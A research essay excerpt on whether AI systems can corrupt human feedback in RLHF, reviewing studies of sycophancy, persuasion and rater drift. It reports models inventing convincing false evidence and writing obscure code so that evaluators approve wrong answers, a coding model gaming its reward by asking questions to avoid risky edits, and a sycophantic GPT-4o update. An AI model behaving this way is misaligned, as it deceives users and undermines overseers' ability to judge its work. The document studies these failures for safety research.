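The optimist can reply that raters could be asked again later. In the example, raters who chose again after a month would put B first as long as less than 10/12, or 83 percent, of the push remained. The studies of political persuasion all found lower retention than that after about a month, although changed beliefs about conspiracy theories lasted better.

The best evidence for the value of asking again comes from *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which trained two versions of a shopping assistant on feedback from a language model playing the customer. The model judged one version right after the conversation and the decision to buy, and the other only after learning how the purchase had turned out. The study then tested both versions on 200 people. Each person had to find a product that met a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution,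 and depended on the assistant for product information. People rated the assistant from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the assistant again.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
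| Share who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better assistant. The second ratings differed by more than a point.

However, people gave both ratings in the same session, so they lowered their opinion of the first assistant because they had found out that it misled them, not because its influence had faded. Without that information, many of them might still have been content with the wrong television a month later. Later judgment is therefore most useful when evaluators learn something in the meantime, as the puzzle experiments by Jones and colleagues also suggested.

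Waiting for real outcomes can be slow or dangerous, so Liang and colleagues had a language model simulate them. They argue that even a flawed simulation can remove the incentive to mislead, as long as it doesn't depend on what the assistant told the customer. An assistant that exaggerates a television's resolution can raise a customer's expectations, but it can't change the simulated result of plugging the television in. This works for requirements that somebody can check, but an answer about whether a policy is fair has no comparable outcome to show the rater.

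Developers could also use evaluators who never saw the persuasion. Since judging an answer normally requires reading it, these evaluators would have to judge something else, such as whether the code runs or whether the airline has a record of the booking. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user can check the result, and mixing in verified outcomes where they exist. It also suggests learning from what users do next, such as returning a purchase, repeating a request or canceling.

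Cursor already uses some signals of this kind. Jackson and colleagues track whether the model's edits stay in a user's code, and a version trained on user responses improved this measure by 2.28 percent. But later behavior is a proxy that a system can exploit. Cursor's model learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it lost no reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

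### Standards set in advance

Developers can also write instructions on what counts as a good answer before the system writes one, so that the answer's wording can't influence the instructions. Such instructions do affect labels. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) found that training people before they gave their preferences led to reward functions that better matched what the people were meant to value. This is also a reason to keep the system being trained from helping to write the instructions, since whoever writes them influences every label that follows.

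A standard helps only if somebody tests the system against it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's written standard for its models, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy, but none of the company's tests before release measured sycophancy.

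Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, but some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and released the update. It finished the release on a Friday, watched how people used the model over the weekend, and began withdrawing it on Monday. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

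Optimists can cite how quickly OpenAI corrected the problem in this episode. But the company did so by restoring the previous model, after momentary approval had already helped to train and release the faulty one. The behavior was also easy to notice, and a model that won approval with subtler errors might have stayed in use much longer.

### When each side is right

The larger the push, the more later judgments a developer needs. In the example, persuaded raters choose A 52 percent of the time and unexposed people choose it 40 percent of the time. If unexposed people supply more than one label in six, A's overall share falls below 50 percent and B ranks first again. Raters who have had a month to recover would have to supply about 28 percent of the labels, because they are still partly persuaded. If the push were 30 points instead of 12, unexposed people would have to supply more than two-thirds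 of the labels. These figures assume that everyone compares the same two answers and that each label counts equally.

A short-lived opinion change does not corrupt a feedback signal when it is small compared with the real differences in quality, or when it favors good and bad answers equally. Larger changes do not corrupt the signal either if enough labels come from people who have recovered, have learned the outcome or never read the persuasive text. But those labels have to concern the same answers, or at least the same kind of answer. A recovered rater who moves on to a new answer from the same system may be swayed again, and the new label then repeats the old error.

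An opinion change that lasts only a few minutes can still corrupt a feedback signal when raters face close choices, the system's answers push them in a consistent direction, and developers train on the labels without checking them later.

Later judgment is also a safeguard only if the evaluator has recovered from the persuasion, and Bob, the convert to conspiracy theories, never does. Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of what it would mean for an AI system to serve people whose preferences change, and found that each either tended to produce undesirable influence or made the system too cautious. The later judgment of a television that lacks 8K resolution is better because it matches the facts. But when an answer has changed what the evaluator wants, there may be no fact that settles whether the earlier or the later judgment should count.

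## Can a model win approval without changing what evaluators believe?

An AI system can win approval without changing anyone's opinion. It can agree with what the evaluator already believes. It can exploit the limits of checking, either by making mistakes that the evaluator has no time to find or by using length, confidence and plausible detail to make weak work look sound. It can also shape the evaluator's judgment on a question where they had no prior view.

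None of these requires the system to change a settled belief, so the difficulty of changing beliefs doesn't limit them. When beliefs are hard to change, that can even help a system that wins approval by agreeing with evaluators, because the beliefs it has to match stay the same.

### Agreeing with the evaluator

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether people prefer answers that agree with them, using data that Anthropic had collected to train assistants. They took 15,000 pairs of answers, each marked with the one a person had preferred. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature affected the choice when the others were equal.

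Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer won, though not always the best. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win. These effects were systematic but modest, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points.

Sharma and colleagues then tested 266 common misconceptions. A user stated each misconception, and one answer corrected it while another agreed with it convincingly. The reward model used to train Claude 2, an early Anthropic assistant, scored the agreeing answer higher than a correction with no explanation 95 percent of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45 percent of the time. Human raters also usually preferred the explained correction, but they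 did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

These raters were not the users who had stated the misconceptions, and they could not look anything up. Some may have shared the mistake, while others may have failed to recognize a well-written falsehood. Shapira and colleagues add that a rater who knows the user is wrong may still choose the agreeing answer because it seems kinder. Only the raters who shared the mistake were rewarding agreement with their own beliefs.

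Newer experiments have users judge answers to their own questions. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. One version affirmed what the person had done and the other did not. People rated the affirming version's answers about 9 percent higher in quality and trusted it more. They also became more convinced that they had been right, by about 1 point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to repair the relationship. Because approval and belief rose together, this experiment can't show whether a system could have won approval without changing belief. In the 2026 *Science* version, Cheng and colleagues report that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did.

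*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) measured approval and opinions separately. It compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had no instructions, one was told to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, and the other two were told to be mildly or strongly agreeable. Each of 200 people used one version to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard. They gave their opinion and their confidence in it before and after each discussion.

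The table also shows how often each version ended with the right answer on a separate test, in which a simulated user kept pressing it to accept a wrong one.

| Instructions | Accuracy under pressure | Discussions where opinion changed | Discussions where confidence fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy first | 81.9% | 36.1% | 13.9% |
| None | 59.6% | 37.7% | 3.6% |
| Mildly agreeable | 44.7% | 35.7% | 7.0% |
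| Strongly agreeable | 8.7% | 38.9% | 9.7% |

People changed their opinions about equally often with all four versions, but they liked the accuracy-first version least. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.78 points lower for respect and 0.64 points lower for satisfaction than the version without instructions. Training on these ratings would push the model away from the accuracy-first behavior.

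The experiment had only about 50 people per version, so it could have missed moderate differences in how often opinions changed. The direction of change did differ, with people who talked to the accuracy-first version moving more toward disagreeing with the policy statements. The instructions changed the model's tone as well as its willingness to disagree, so Naveed and Fain can't say whether people disliked being contradicted or disliked how the model did it.

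More flattery does not always win more approval. Neither of the agreeable versions scored significantly higher than the version without instructions, which already agreed with users' stated views more than 70 percent of the time on three standard tests. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people preferred neutral or affirming answers to critical ones, but rated answers lower once the flattery became excessive. Their ratings of how sycophantic the answers were also rose especially sharply at that point.

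In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried three unlabeled chatbots, and 54.6 percent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. Nearly half still chose the neutral or the challenging chatbot. People's dislike of obvious flattery therefore protects them only from flattery in its crudest form.

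### Exploiting the limits of checking

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on approval makes a model's mistakes harder for people to find. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. Evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, they had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and could run it on test cases they wrote.

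The 35 people who judged answers were mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and the 10 who judged programs were students with experience in the programming language. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and they judged outputs from a model before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the question-answering model, each with a different reward model. One reward model learned from human judgments of similar arguments, which Khan and colleagues had collected for their debate experiments. The other learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, to imitate the evaluators, who had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

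The table shows what happened to the evaluators' verdicts.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs they approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

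Training barely improved the models' correctness in any of the three cases. For programs, approval and evaluators' error rate both rose by about 14 points, as they would if all the additional approvals had gone to wrong programs. Evaluators of the first question-answering model were wrong 58.5 percent of the time, more often than if they had flipped a coin.

Less effort doesn't explain why evaluators made more mistakes after the model's training. They used the full three minutes on the questions before and after training. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests.

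The trained question-answering model invented more believable evidence, including statistics, and chose quotations that seemed to support a wrong answer. Its arguments also became consistent, whereas before training they had sometimes started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed the mistake. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. It also made fewer of the obvious errors that evaluators looked for first.

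As a control, Wen and colleagues rewarded models for the true goal, which was choosing the right answer to questions or writing programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, and evaluators' approval of wrong outputs increased much less than it had under the imperfect rewards. Training had rewarded the question-answering model only for its choice of answer, so its explanations remained unconvincing, and many evaluators said they were unsure. The evaluators had the same weaknesses in both conditions, so the larger increase in approval of wrong outputs came from optimizing a reward that shared those weaknesses.

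### A re-run with a newer model

The training in these experiments had serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that it cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 percent of the questions became unanswerable for the model. The reward models did not see the passages. Since neither the model nor the reward models had much information about which answers were correct, training could mainly make the arguments sound better. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model learned to choose the same answer letter about 98 percent of the time.

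They then repaired the setup that used Chatbot Arena preferences by replacing Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, letting the model reason before answering, and giving both the model and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose during training from 49 to 72 percent, whereas in the original study it had stayed near 50. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance, but training no longer had the combined effect of raising the reward and lowering accuracy. The shortened passages therefore can't fully explain the original result.

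Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations or repair the other two setups. They found a milder version of the problem in the programming task, where the experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited program length, which may have encouraged the dense programs that evaluators found hard to read. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is realistic in human evaluation, but their paper had not mentioned these restrictions.

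The re-run is a strong reason not to treat the original error rates as typical of RLHF. But the original evaluators had the full passage and still approved more wrong answers after the model was trained, so the study shows that a model can learn to fool people who have little time to check, at least when it can't find the right answer itself. A programming error caused that condition here, but a question that is too hard for the model could have the same effect. Answering correctly was a good way to earn a higher reward in the repaired setup, but a model that can't answer correctly may be able to earn one only by sounding right.

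### When the evaluator had no settled view

An evaluator who has never thought about a question still has to give a rating. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of survey research to argue that many training labels do not record a preference the evaluator held before being asked. In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Other research shows that people often form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

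Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar behavior in two collections of human ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms. They compared the same person's ratings of very similar items and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. About 20 percent of the pairs in PRISM and 36 percent in PluriHarms were inconsistent. One person rated the same exchange, in which a user wrote "Hello" and the AI offered to help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated the harmfulness of two requests for sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0, although the requests differed mainly in technical wording.

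Among 44 inconsistent pairs of ratings for identical exchanges in PRISM, the researchers judged that 57 percent reflected no real preference and another 32 percent reflected a preference the person had formed on the spot. For example, one person rated the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because such an answer can seem either balanced or evasive. These percentages apply only to the inconsistent pairs, not to all labels.

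In PluriHarms, people with less consistent ratings also judged requests to be about 13 points less harmful on average than people with more consistent ratings did. For 18.6 percent of requests, removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether the request was harmful.

The 13 points are the gap between the two groups, so if both gave equally many ratings, removing the less consistent group would raise the overall average by only about half that. Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, because someone who rates every request at 100 is perfectly consistent. People who give high ratings also have less room to vary, which could produce part of the gap. Participants rated how harmful a request was rather than choosing between two answers, so the 18.6 percent isn't an estimate of how many preference labels would change in ordinary RLHF.

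The results show that the wording of an item can strongly affect a rating when the person has no firm view of its content. An AI system controls the wording of its answers, so training could teach it which wording gets high ratings. The system would not need to argue evaluators out of their views, and they might not feel that they had changed their minds. This is consistent with the larger effects that political chatbots had on unfamiliar questions. But Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether training exploits unsettled judgments, so the risk is plausible but has not been demonstrated.

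Inattention could explain some of the inconsistency, but Ghafouri and colleagues point out that people who passed attention checks were also inconsistent, and that the inconsistency depended on the type of content. Age, politics and other traits hardly predicted who would be inconsistent, so a developer could not avoid the problem by hiring a different kind of person. A weak preference can still be useful. If someone would choose one answer in 75 percent of contexts, their choice is evidence of what they value, provided that the system's wording did not determine which considerations came to mind.

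### Telling exploitation from a change of belief

A high rating looks the same in the training data whether the system exploited a weakness in the evaluator's judgment or changed the evaluator. To distinguish the two, researchers could randomly assign evaluators to judge answers either from a model optimized for approval or from the same model before that training. Both groups would then judge the same set of answers from other sources, on new subjects, without knowing that the study was testing for changes in their judgment.

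If the optimized model only exploits weaknesses, the first group will make more mistakes on that model's answers but do as well as the second group on the common set. If the model has changed the evaluators' standards, for instance by teaching them to trust confident answers, the first group will also judge the common set differently. A test on the same subjects would detect changes in specific beliefs, and repeating it weeks later would show whether they lasted. How standards change over months of rating work is a separate question.

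Researchers could add further conditions to identify the weakness.

| What won the approval | What should reduce it | Effect on judgments of unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the evaluator | Evaluators with the opposite view | None |
| Limits of checking | More time, better tools or a known right answer | None |
| An unsettled judgment | Averaging over several wordings of the same answer | Little or none |
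| A lasting change in standards | Evaluators who have never seen the system's answers | A shift compared with the other group |

Wen and colleagues' experiment already includes part of this comparison. The same people judged randomly assigned outputs from before and after training, and most made more mistakes on the trained model's outputs. A general decline in their standards would have increased their mistakes on both. This suggests that something in the outputs caused the difference, although it doesn't rule out a smaller lasting change in the evaluators as well.

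A convincing test for lasting change would have to be large. By a common rule of thumb, detecting a difference of size *d* between two error rates near *p* takes about 16 × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*² judgments in each group. If evaluators are wrong about half the time, detecting a 5-point change takes

16 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² = 1,600 judgments per group.

One person's judgments tend to resemble each other, so the number actually needed would be higher. An experiment with a few hundred judgments could find no difference even if there were a change that mattered for training.

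### Can developers correct stable weaknesses?

The optimist can reply that these weaknesses are easier to deal with than shifts in what evaluators believe. If evaluators reliably favor agreement, confidence or code that passes simple tests, researchers can measure the bias once and developers can correct for it. One measurement would not be enough if evaluators' values kept changing.

Good evidence supports this reply. Sharma and colleagues made Claude 2's reward model less sycophantic just by adding a request for truthful answers to the text it scored. Shapira and colleagues cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which penalizing agreement in the reward made the selected answers less sycophantic. Chandna and colleagues' repaired training also shows that giving the model and its reward access to the relevant facts can turn optimization toward accuracy.

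But a stable weakness is also easier for an optimizer to learn, because whatever worked in one round of training will work in the next. Developers therefore have to find and correct it before the model learns to exploit it heavily. Naveed and Fain's results suggest that knowing about a weakness is not enough to correct it. GPT-5.4-mini was still highly agreeable about three years after Sharma and colleagues described the bias in preference data. Correcting it may also lower users' approval, since they were less satisfied with the accuracy-first version.

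Partial corrections can leave much of the sycophancy in place. Sharma and colleagues instructed a model to be sycophantic, had it write 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions, and used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best answer to each. About 75 percent of the chosen answers were sycophantic. With a perfect judge, about 25 percent would have been, so the reward model often chose a sycophantic answer when a truthful one was available.

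The problem is also difficult to detect from a model's internal activity. Wen and colleagues tried a detection method that reads this activity. It had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' own models. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee found in *Alignment Tampering* (2026) that RLHF can also reinforce biases in a model's own candidate answers, and they consider how to prevent this an open problem.

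The reply is most convincing where someone can establish the right answer. A developer can run every available test on a program, give evaluators more time on a sample of answers, and measure how often their quick verdicts were wrong. Verdicts on questions of value can't be checked against a right answer in this way. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small share of items in different wordings, then giving less weight to labels that change with the wording. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether this produces better reward models. A simple repeat test would also miss a system that had found wording with the same effect every time, because its evaluators would give consistent ratings.

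## Do evaluators' standards shift over long labeling campaigns?

Most persuasion experiments follow people after a single conversation, but a paid rater may read a model's answers for months. If the rater's standards change, every later label will reflect the change. Testing specialists call this *rater drift*, a change over time in how severely or consistently the same person judges comparable items. Drift has many ordinary causes, so finding it in these raters would not by itself show that a model had influenced them.

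### Drift among examiners

Exam boards worry about drift in examiners' standards because a student's mark shouldn't depend on whether the examiner read the essay first or last. Quellmalz (1980), in *Problems in Stabilizing the Judgment Process*, distinguished raters who stray from agreed criteria during one scoring session from raters who apply the criteria differently in separate sessions. Park (2011), in *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory*, reviews later studies that found changes in severity among people judging essays, oral exams and dramatic performances. In one study of a large test, trained raters' severity differed on each of seven days of marking.

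Experience does not seem to prevent drift. *Rater effects on essay scoring* (Leckie and Baird, 2011) compared novice markers, experienced markers and team leaders. The three groups were about equally accurate and changed in similar ways, but individual markers' accuracy varied significantly over time.

Shifts in evaluators' standards are often small. *Changes in the severity of marking*, a 2009 report for England's National Assessment Agency, examined periodic checks in which markers of a national English writing test scored work that already had a "true" mark agreed by a panel of experts. By the fifth check, new markers had become about half a mark more lenient on the shorter writing task, and experienced markers about a quarter of a mark. Both groups had started out too strict, so the drift made them more accurate. But markers knew when the agency was checking them and could lose their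 jobs over poor results, so they may have been more careful than usual.

Drift can also have little effect on final scores when it goes in different directions. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) describes three rounds of a test that several American states used between 2016 and 2018. Raters became slightly stricter on short English answers, and on essays they became stricter about some qualities and more lenient about others. Together, these changes moved students' scores by less than 1 point on scales at least 432 points wide. Measurement Incorporated is a test-scoring company, so it has an interest in a reassuring result, but the finding fits the English one.

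Examiners' standards can drift without a trend appearing in their ordinary scores. *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* (Yeates, Moult and colleagues, 2022) studied a medical school exam in which examiners scored students performing clinical tasks, and some also scored videos of other students in between. One group of examiners scored a given video early in the session and another group scored it late. On a scale from 6 to 27, the videos averaged 19.9 points early and 18.6 late. The full set of scores, which came mostly from live students, showed no such trend.

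Since the videos were identical, the drop must have come from the examiners. Its direction would have been hard to predict. In one earlier exam that Yeates and colleagues review, scores rose by 0.88 percent with each successive task. In another they fell by 0.14 percent, and in a third there was no general drift.

Examiners' standards usually drift only slightly and in no consistent direction, so some of the drift will cancel out across raters. That favors the optimistic view, but students write their essays without seeing the marker's previous decisions, whereas training adjusts a model to what its raters have rewarded so far.

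### Which changes in standards matter for training

Examination research mostly measures raters' severity, which doesn't affect a choice between two answers if it applies to both equally. A rater who becomes 1 point stricter about everything lowers both scores by 1, so the difference between them, which is all the Bradley-Terry model uses, stays the same. Severity matters more when raters score one answer at a time or decide whether to approve it.

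Raters can also become worse at telling good work from bad. In simulations, Park found that changes in raters' severity barely affected how accurately a statistical model sorted essays into score categories, while changes in their ability to distinguish essays mattered more. Raters who perceived only half of a 2-point difference between two answers would still usually choose the better one, but they would do so 73 percent of the time instead of 88, so their labels would contain less information.

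The most harmful change would be in what raters value. In an invented example, answer A is wrong but confident, and answer B is correct but hesitant. At first, raters give B 1 point for being correct and A 0.6 points for its confidence. B leads by 0.4 points, and raters choose it 60 percent of the time. After months of reading confident answers, they give A 1.2 points for its confidence. A now leads by 0.2 points, and raters choose it 55 percent of the time.

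A developer who monitored only how strict these raters were might notice no change. The small drift in exam scores is therefore limited evidence about whether an AI system could change what its evaluators look for.

### Standards depend on what people have seen recently

A rater's standard can shift just because the material changes. In the first of seven studies in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), students judged whether each of 1,000 dots was blue. The analysis included only 21 students. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some of the students, who then began to call purple dots blue.

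The same thing happened with more complicated judgments. When threatening faces became rare, people saw more neutral faces as threatening. In the last study, participants played members of an ethics board and reviewed 240 research proposals. Once clearly unethical proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones. In the experiments with dots, the effect persisted when Levari and colleagues warned people about it, told them to be consistent and paid them to follow that instruction.

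If raters of AI answers behave the same way, they will become stricter about small flaws as a model makes fewer serious mistakes. That could usefully keep up the pressure to improve. It would also make this month's ratings hard to compare with last month's, since a better model might get the same average score from stricter raters.

The effect also worked in reverse. When the researchers made blue dots more common, people called fewer borderline dots blue. By analogy, if training made flattery more common, raters might stop noticing the milder cases. The model would then benefit from a change in its evaluators' standards that it never argued for. This is speculative, because nobody in these studies judged AI answers, and the researchers tested the reverse effect only with dots. Raters who see a flattering answer next to a plain one can also compare the two directly, while people in the dot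 study judged one dot at a time.

### Annotators who judged the same items twice

Three studies from 2026 asked people to repeat their own judgments. The number of people was small in all of them.

| Study | People | Repeated items | Time between judgments | Same answer both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markiewicz and colleagues | 25 | 30 texts each | About 3 weeks | 65% of labels |
| Zamaraeva and colleagues | 2 | 40 each per batch | Within one batch | 76% and 84% |
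| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 10 | 75 comparisons in total | 3 days | 68% |

In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) had 25 people label social influence techniques, such as flattery, in AI-generated dialogues. The annotators were psychologists, communication experts, teachers, parents and adolescents. Each labeled 30 dialogues in the first week, about 174 others over the next two weeks, and the original 30 again in the final week.

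The annotators assigned almost the same number of labels in both rounds, 1,821 and then 1,816, so they had not become more inclined to see influence overall. But on average only 65 percent of the labels for each technique stayed in place. In the second round, they used the label "liking" 25 percent less often and "labeling" (influencing people by describing them in a certain way) 46 percent more often. Markiewicz and colleagues think the annotators had learned to replace a vague category with more specific ones. The annotators also worked faster and felt more certain.

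To test whether the later labels were better, the researchers gave a language model 30 labeled examples from either the first or the last round and had it label the dialogues from the middle of the campaign. Its score for overlap with the annotators' labels was 0.521 with first-round examples and 0.536 with last-round examples. The same annotators had produced the labels used for scoring, so this small gain may show only that their standard in the middle of the campaign was closer to their final one than to their first.

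*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) is closer to RLHF because people chose between two responses. Both answered a question the participant had once asked ChatGPT, and one used personal information about them. Ten people returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68 percent of the time. Agreement was 74 percent where they had originally found one response much better and 59 percent where they had found it only slightly better.

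Three days is a short time for a person's standards to change, so most of this disagreement is probably ordinary inconsistency from unsettled preferences. This makes the 65 percent from the longer campaign harder to interpret, because nobody in that study labeled the 30 dialogues twice without doing the labeling work in between. We can't tell how many labels would have changed anyway.

Unlike mere inconsistency, drift has a direction. In the three-day study, people changed their answer in 24 of the 75 comparisons. Suppose all 24 changes were between a longer and a shorter answer. With no drift, about 12 would go each way. A split of 18 to 6 in favor of longer answers would be fairly good evidence of drift, because a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 2 percent of the time. A split of 17 to 7 would be weaker evidence, since chance would produce one at least that uneven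 about 6 percent of the time. With so few repeats, the study could detect only a strong drift.

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of such a directional shift in one person. The study examines the phrase "rather than", which has become about seven times as common in papers on language technology since 2019. Two of the researchers labeled 1,000 uses of the phrase as annoying or legitimate, without knowing which year each came from. The 1,000 included hidden repeats of items they had already judged.

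The first annotator found 11.5 percent of the uses from 2026 papers annoying in this set, and 17.9 percent in another set labeled later. The second annotator's rate fell from 8.3 to 5.0 percent. The sets contained different sentences, so chance may explain part of both changes. The first annotator also reported becoming more sensitive to the phrase, which fits the rise. If two annotators' standards can drift in opposite directions, the average of their rates would change less than either rate.

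### Why a rater's answers change

Tiredness and mood can affect judgment without changing anyone's views. People who rate videotaped school lessons give more favorable ratings when they are in a better mood, even with training, certification tests and regular meetings to keep their standards aligned. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that something similar happens to people who rate AI answers under lasting strain. They predict that the longer raters are exposed to distressing material, the more they will prefer answers that validate feelings immediately and unconditionally. Models trained on these choices should then show this style mainly when users write about crisis, loneliness or loss, and hardly at all on neutral questions.

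This is still a hypothesis. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from people who moderate harmful content, with little direct evidence from people who choose between AI answers. A model's warmth could also be a deliberate choice by its developer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit to check whether raters' preferences change during a work session, or change in many raters at once when the share of disturbing prompts rises. If preferences stayed stable after accounting for the topic, the model version and the instructions, that would count against the hypothesis. The most direct test requires records of each rater's work, which outsiders can't get.

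Standards can also drift because raters learn, which a developer would want. A rater who has seen hundreds of wrong answers may get better at spotting them, so a developer who treated all drift as harmful might discard the best labels. In the study of social influence, psychologists and communication experts were more self-consistent than the other annotators, and agreement among these experts rose slightly during the campaign.

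Changes in labeling caused by new instructions can be mistaken for learning. Markiewicz and colleagues held a session after the first round to answer annotators' questions. They avoided discussing particular texts, but their answers may still have affected how people labeled the dialogues the second time.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* shows that a task's design can change the standard people judge by. People compared two short drives by a simulated vehicle that earned points for collecting coins and reaching a goal. They could choose by the points each drive earned or by how good the driver's decisions were. The researchers moved people toward either standard by training them or showing them the relevant numbers. Changing only the question had a weaker effect, which was significant in some settings but not others.

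These changes did not require people to want anything different, because the rules for earning points stayed the same. People also stopped following the intended standard when they had to apply their training to a new kind of task, possibly because the work had tired them. A developer who rewrites the rating instructions mid-campaign could therefore cause a sudden change in the labels that has nothing to do with the model.

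The remaining cause is that the answers themselves influence raters. Persuasion experiments make this plausible. Conversations about one conspiracy theory slightly lowered belief in others for at least two months, and a chatbot's effect on moral judgments lasted at least two weeks. If such effects added up over many answers, as the earlier calculation of repeated exposure allows, a rater's standards could shift a lot.

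But long exposure can also turn people against a system's habits, as it seems to have done for the annotator who grew tired of "rather than". Zamaraeva and colleagues found that human raters and reward models tend to favor answers containing the phrase. They suspect that it sounds careful in a single answer and that comparing two answers doesn't reveal how tiresome it becomes with repetition. If so, experienced raters might correct a fault that new raters would reward. However, the annotators were looking for this phrase, and an ordinary rater with no reason to notice it might get used to it.

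### Three ways to detect drift

When a model and its raters both change, average ratings can't show which caused a change in scores. Testing companies solve this with *anchor items*, fixed pieces of work that raters judge repeatedly among new material. The videos in the medical exam served this purpose.

An invented example shows how anchors separate the two causes. Over three months, the average rating of a chatbot's new answers falls from 7.0 to 6.5, which suggests that the chatbot got worse. In the same period, the average rating of a fixed set of old answers falls from 6.0 to 5.2. The old answers did not change, so the raters became 0.8 points stricter. If they were equally strict about the new answers, the chatbot improved by

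−0.5 − (−0.8) = 0.3 points.

Anchors can miss the drift that matters most here. If they come from an early version of the model, they may lack the features that later versions learned to use. Raters who had come to overvalue confident citations, for example, would judge anchors without citations as before. To catch this drift, developers would need to keep adding anchors from newer versions, each carefully judged by people who had not been rating the model. Raters who recognize an anchor as a test may also judge it more carefully than their normal work, as the English markers may have done.

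With *hidden repeats*, raters judge an item again without being told that they have seen it before. This requires no expert verdict, so it also works for questions of taste. But a rater who remembers the first answer may repeat it, which hides drift, and if the two answers differ, the repeat doesn't show which was better. Repeats also can't detect a change that happened before the rater first saw the item. If a model changed someone's standards in the first week, their answers to items first shown in the second week might look stable.

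A developer could detect such early changes by having newly recruited raters judge the same answers as the experienced ones. If the experienced raters like the current model's style much more, the model may have influenced them. But they may instead have learned something the new raters don't know yet, or the people who disliked the style may have quit. Randomly assigning raters to long or short periods of work would reduce these problems, as long as few people left. It would still miss any influence on both groups, for instance if the new recruits had been using the same chatbot at home.

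### Drift caused by a model that learns from its raters

The three annotation studies used fixed dialogues, papers and responses, so they don't measure drift caused by a model optimized on the same raters' preferences. The examination studies have the same limit. They show that standards move during long periods of judging, but they can't show how far a system that benefits from the movement could push those standards.

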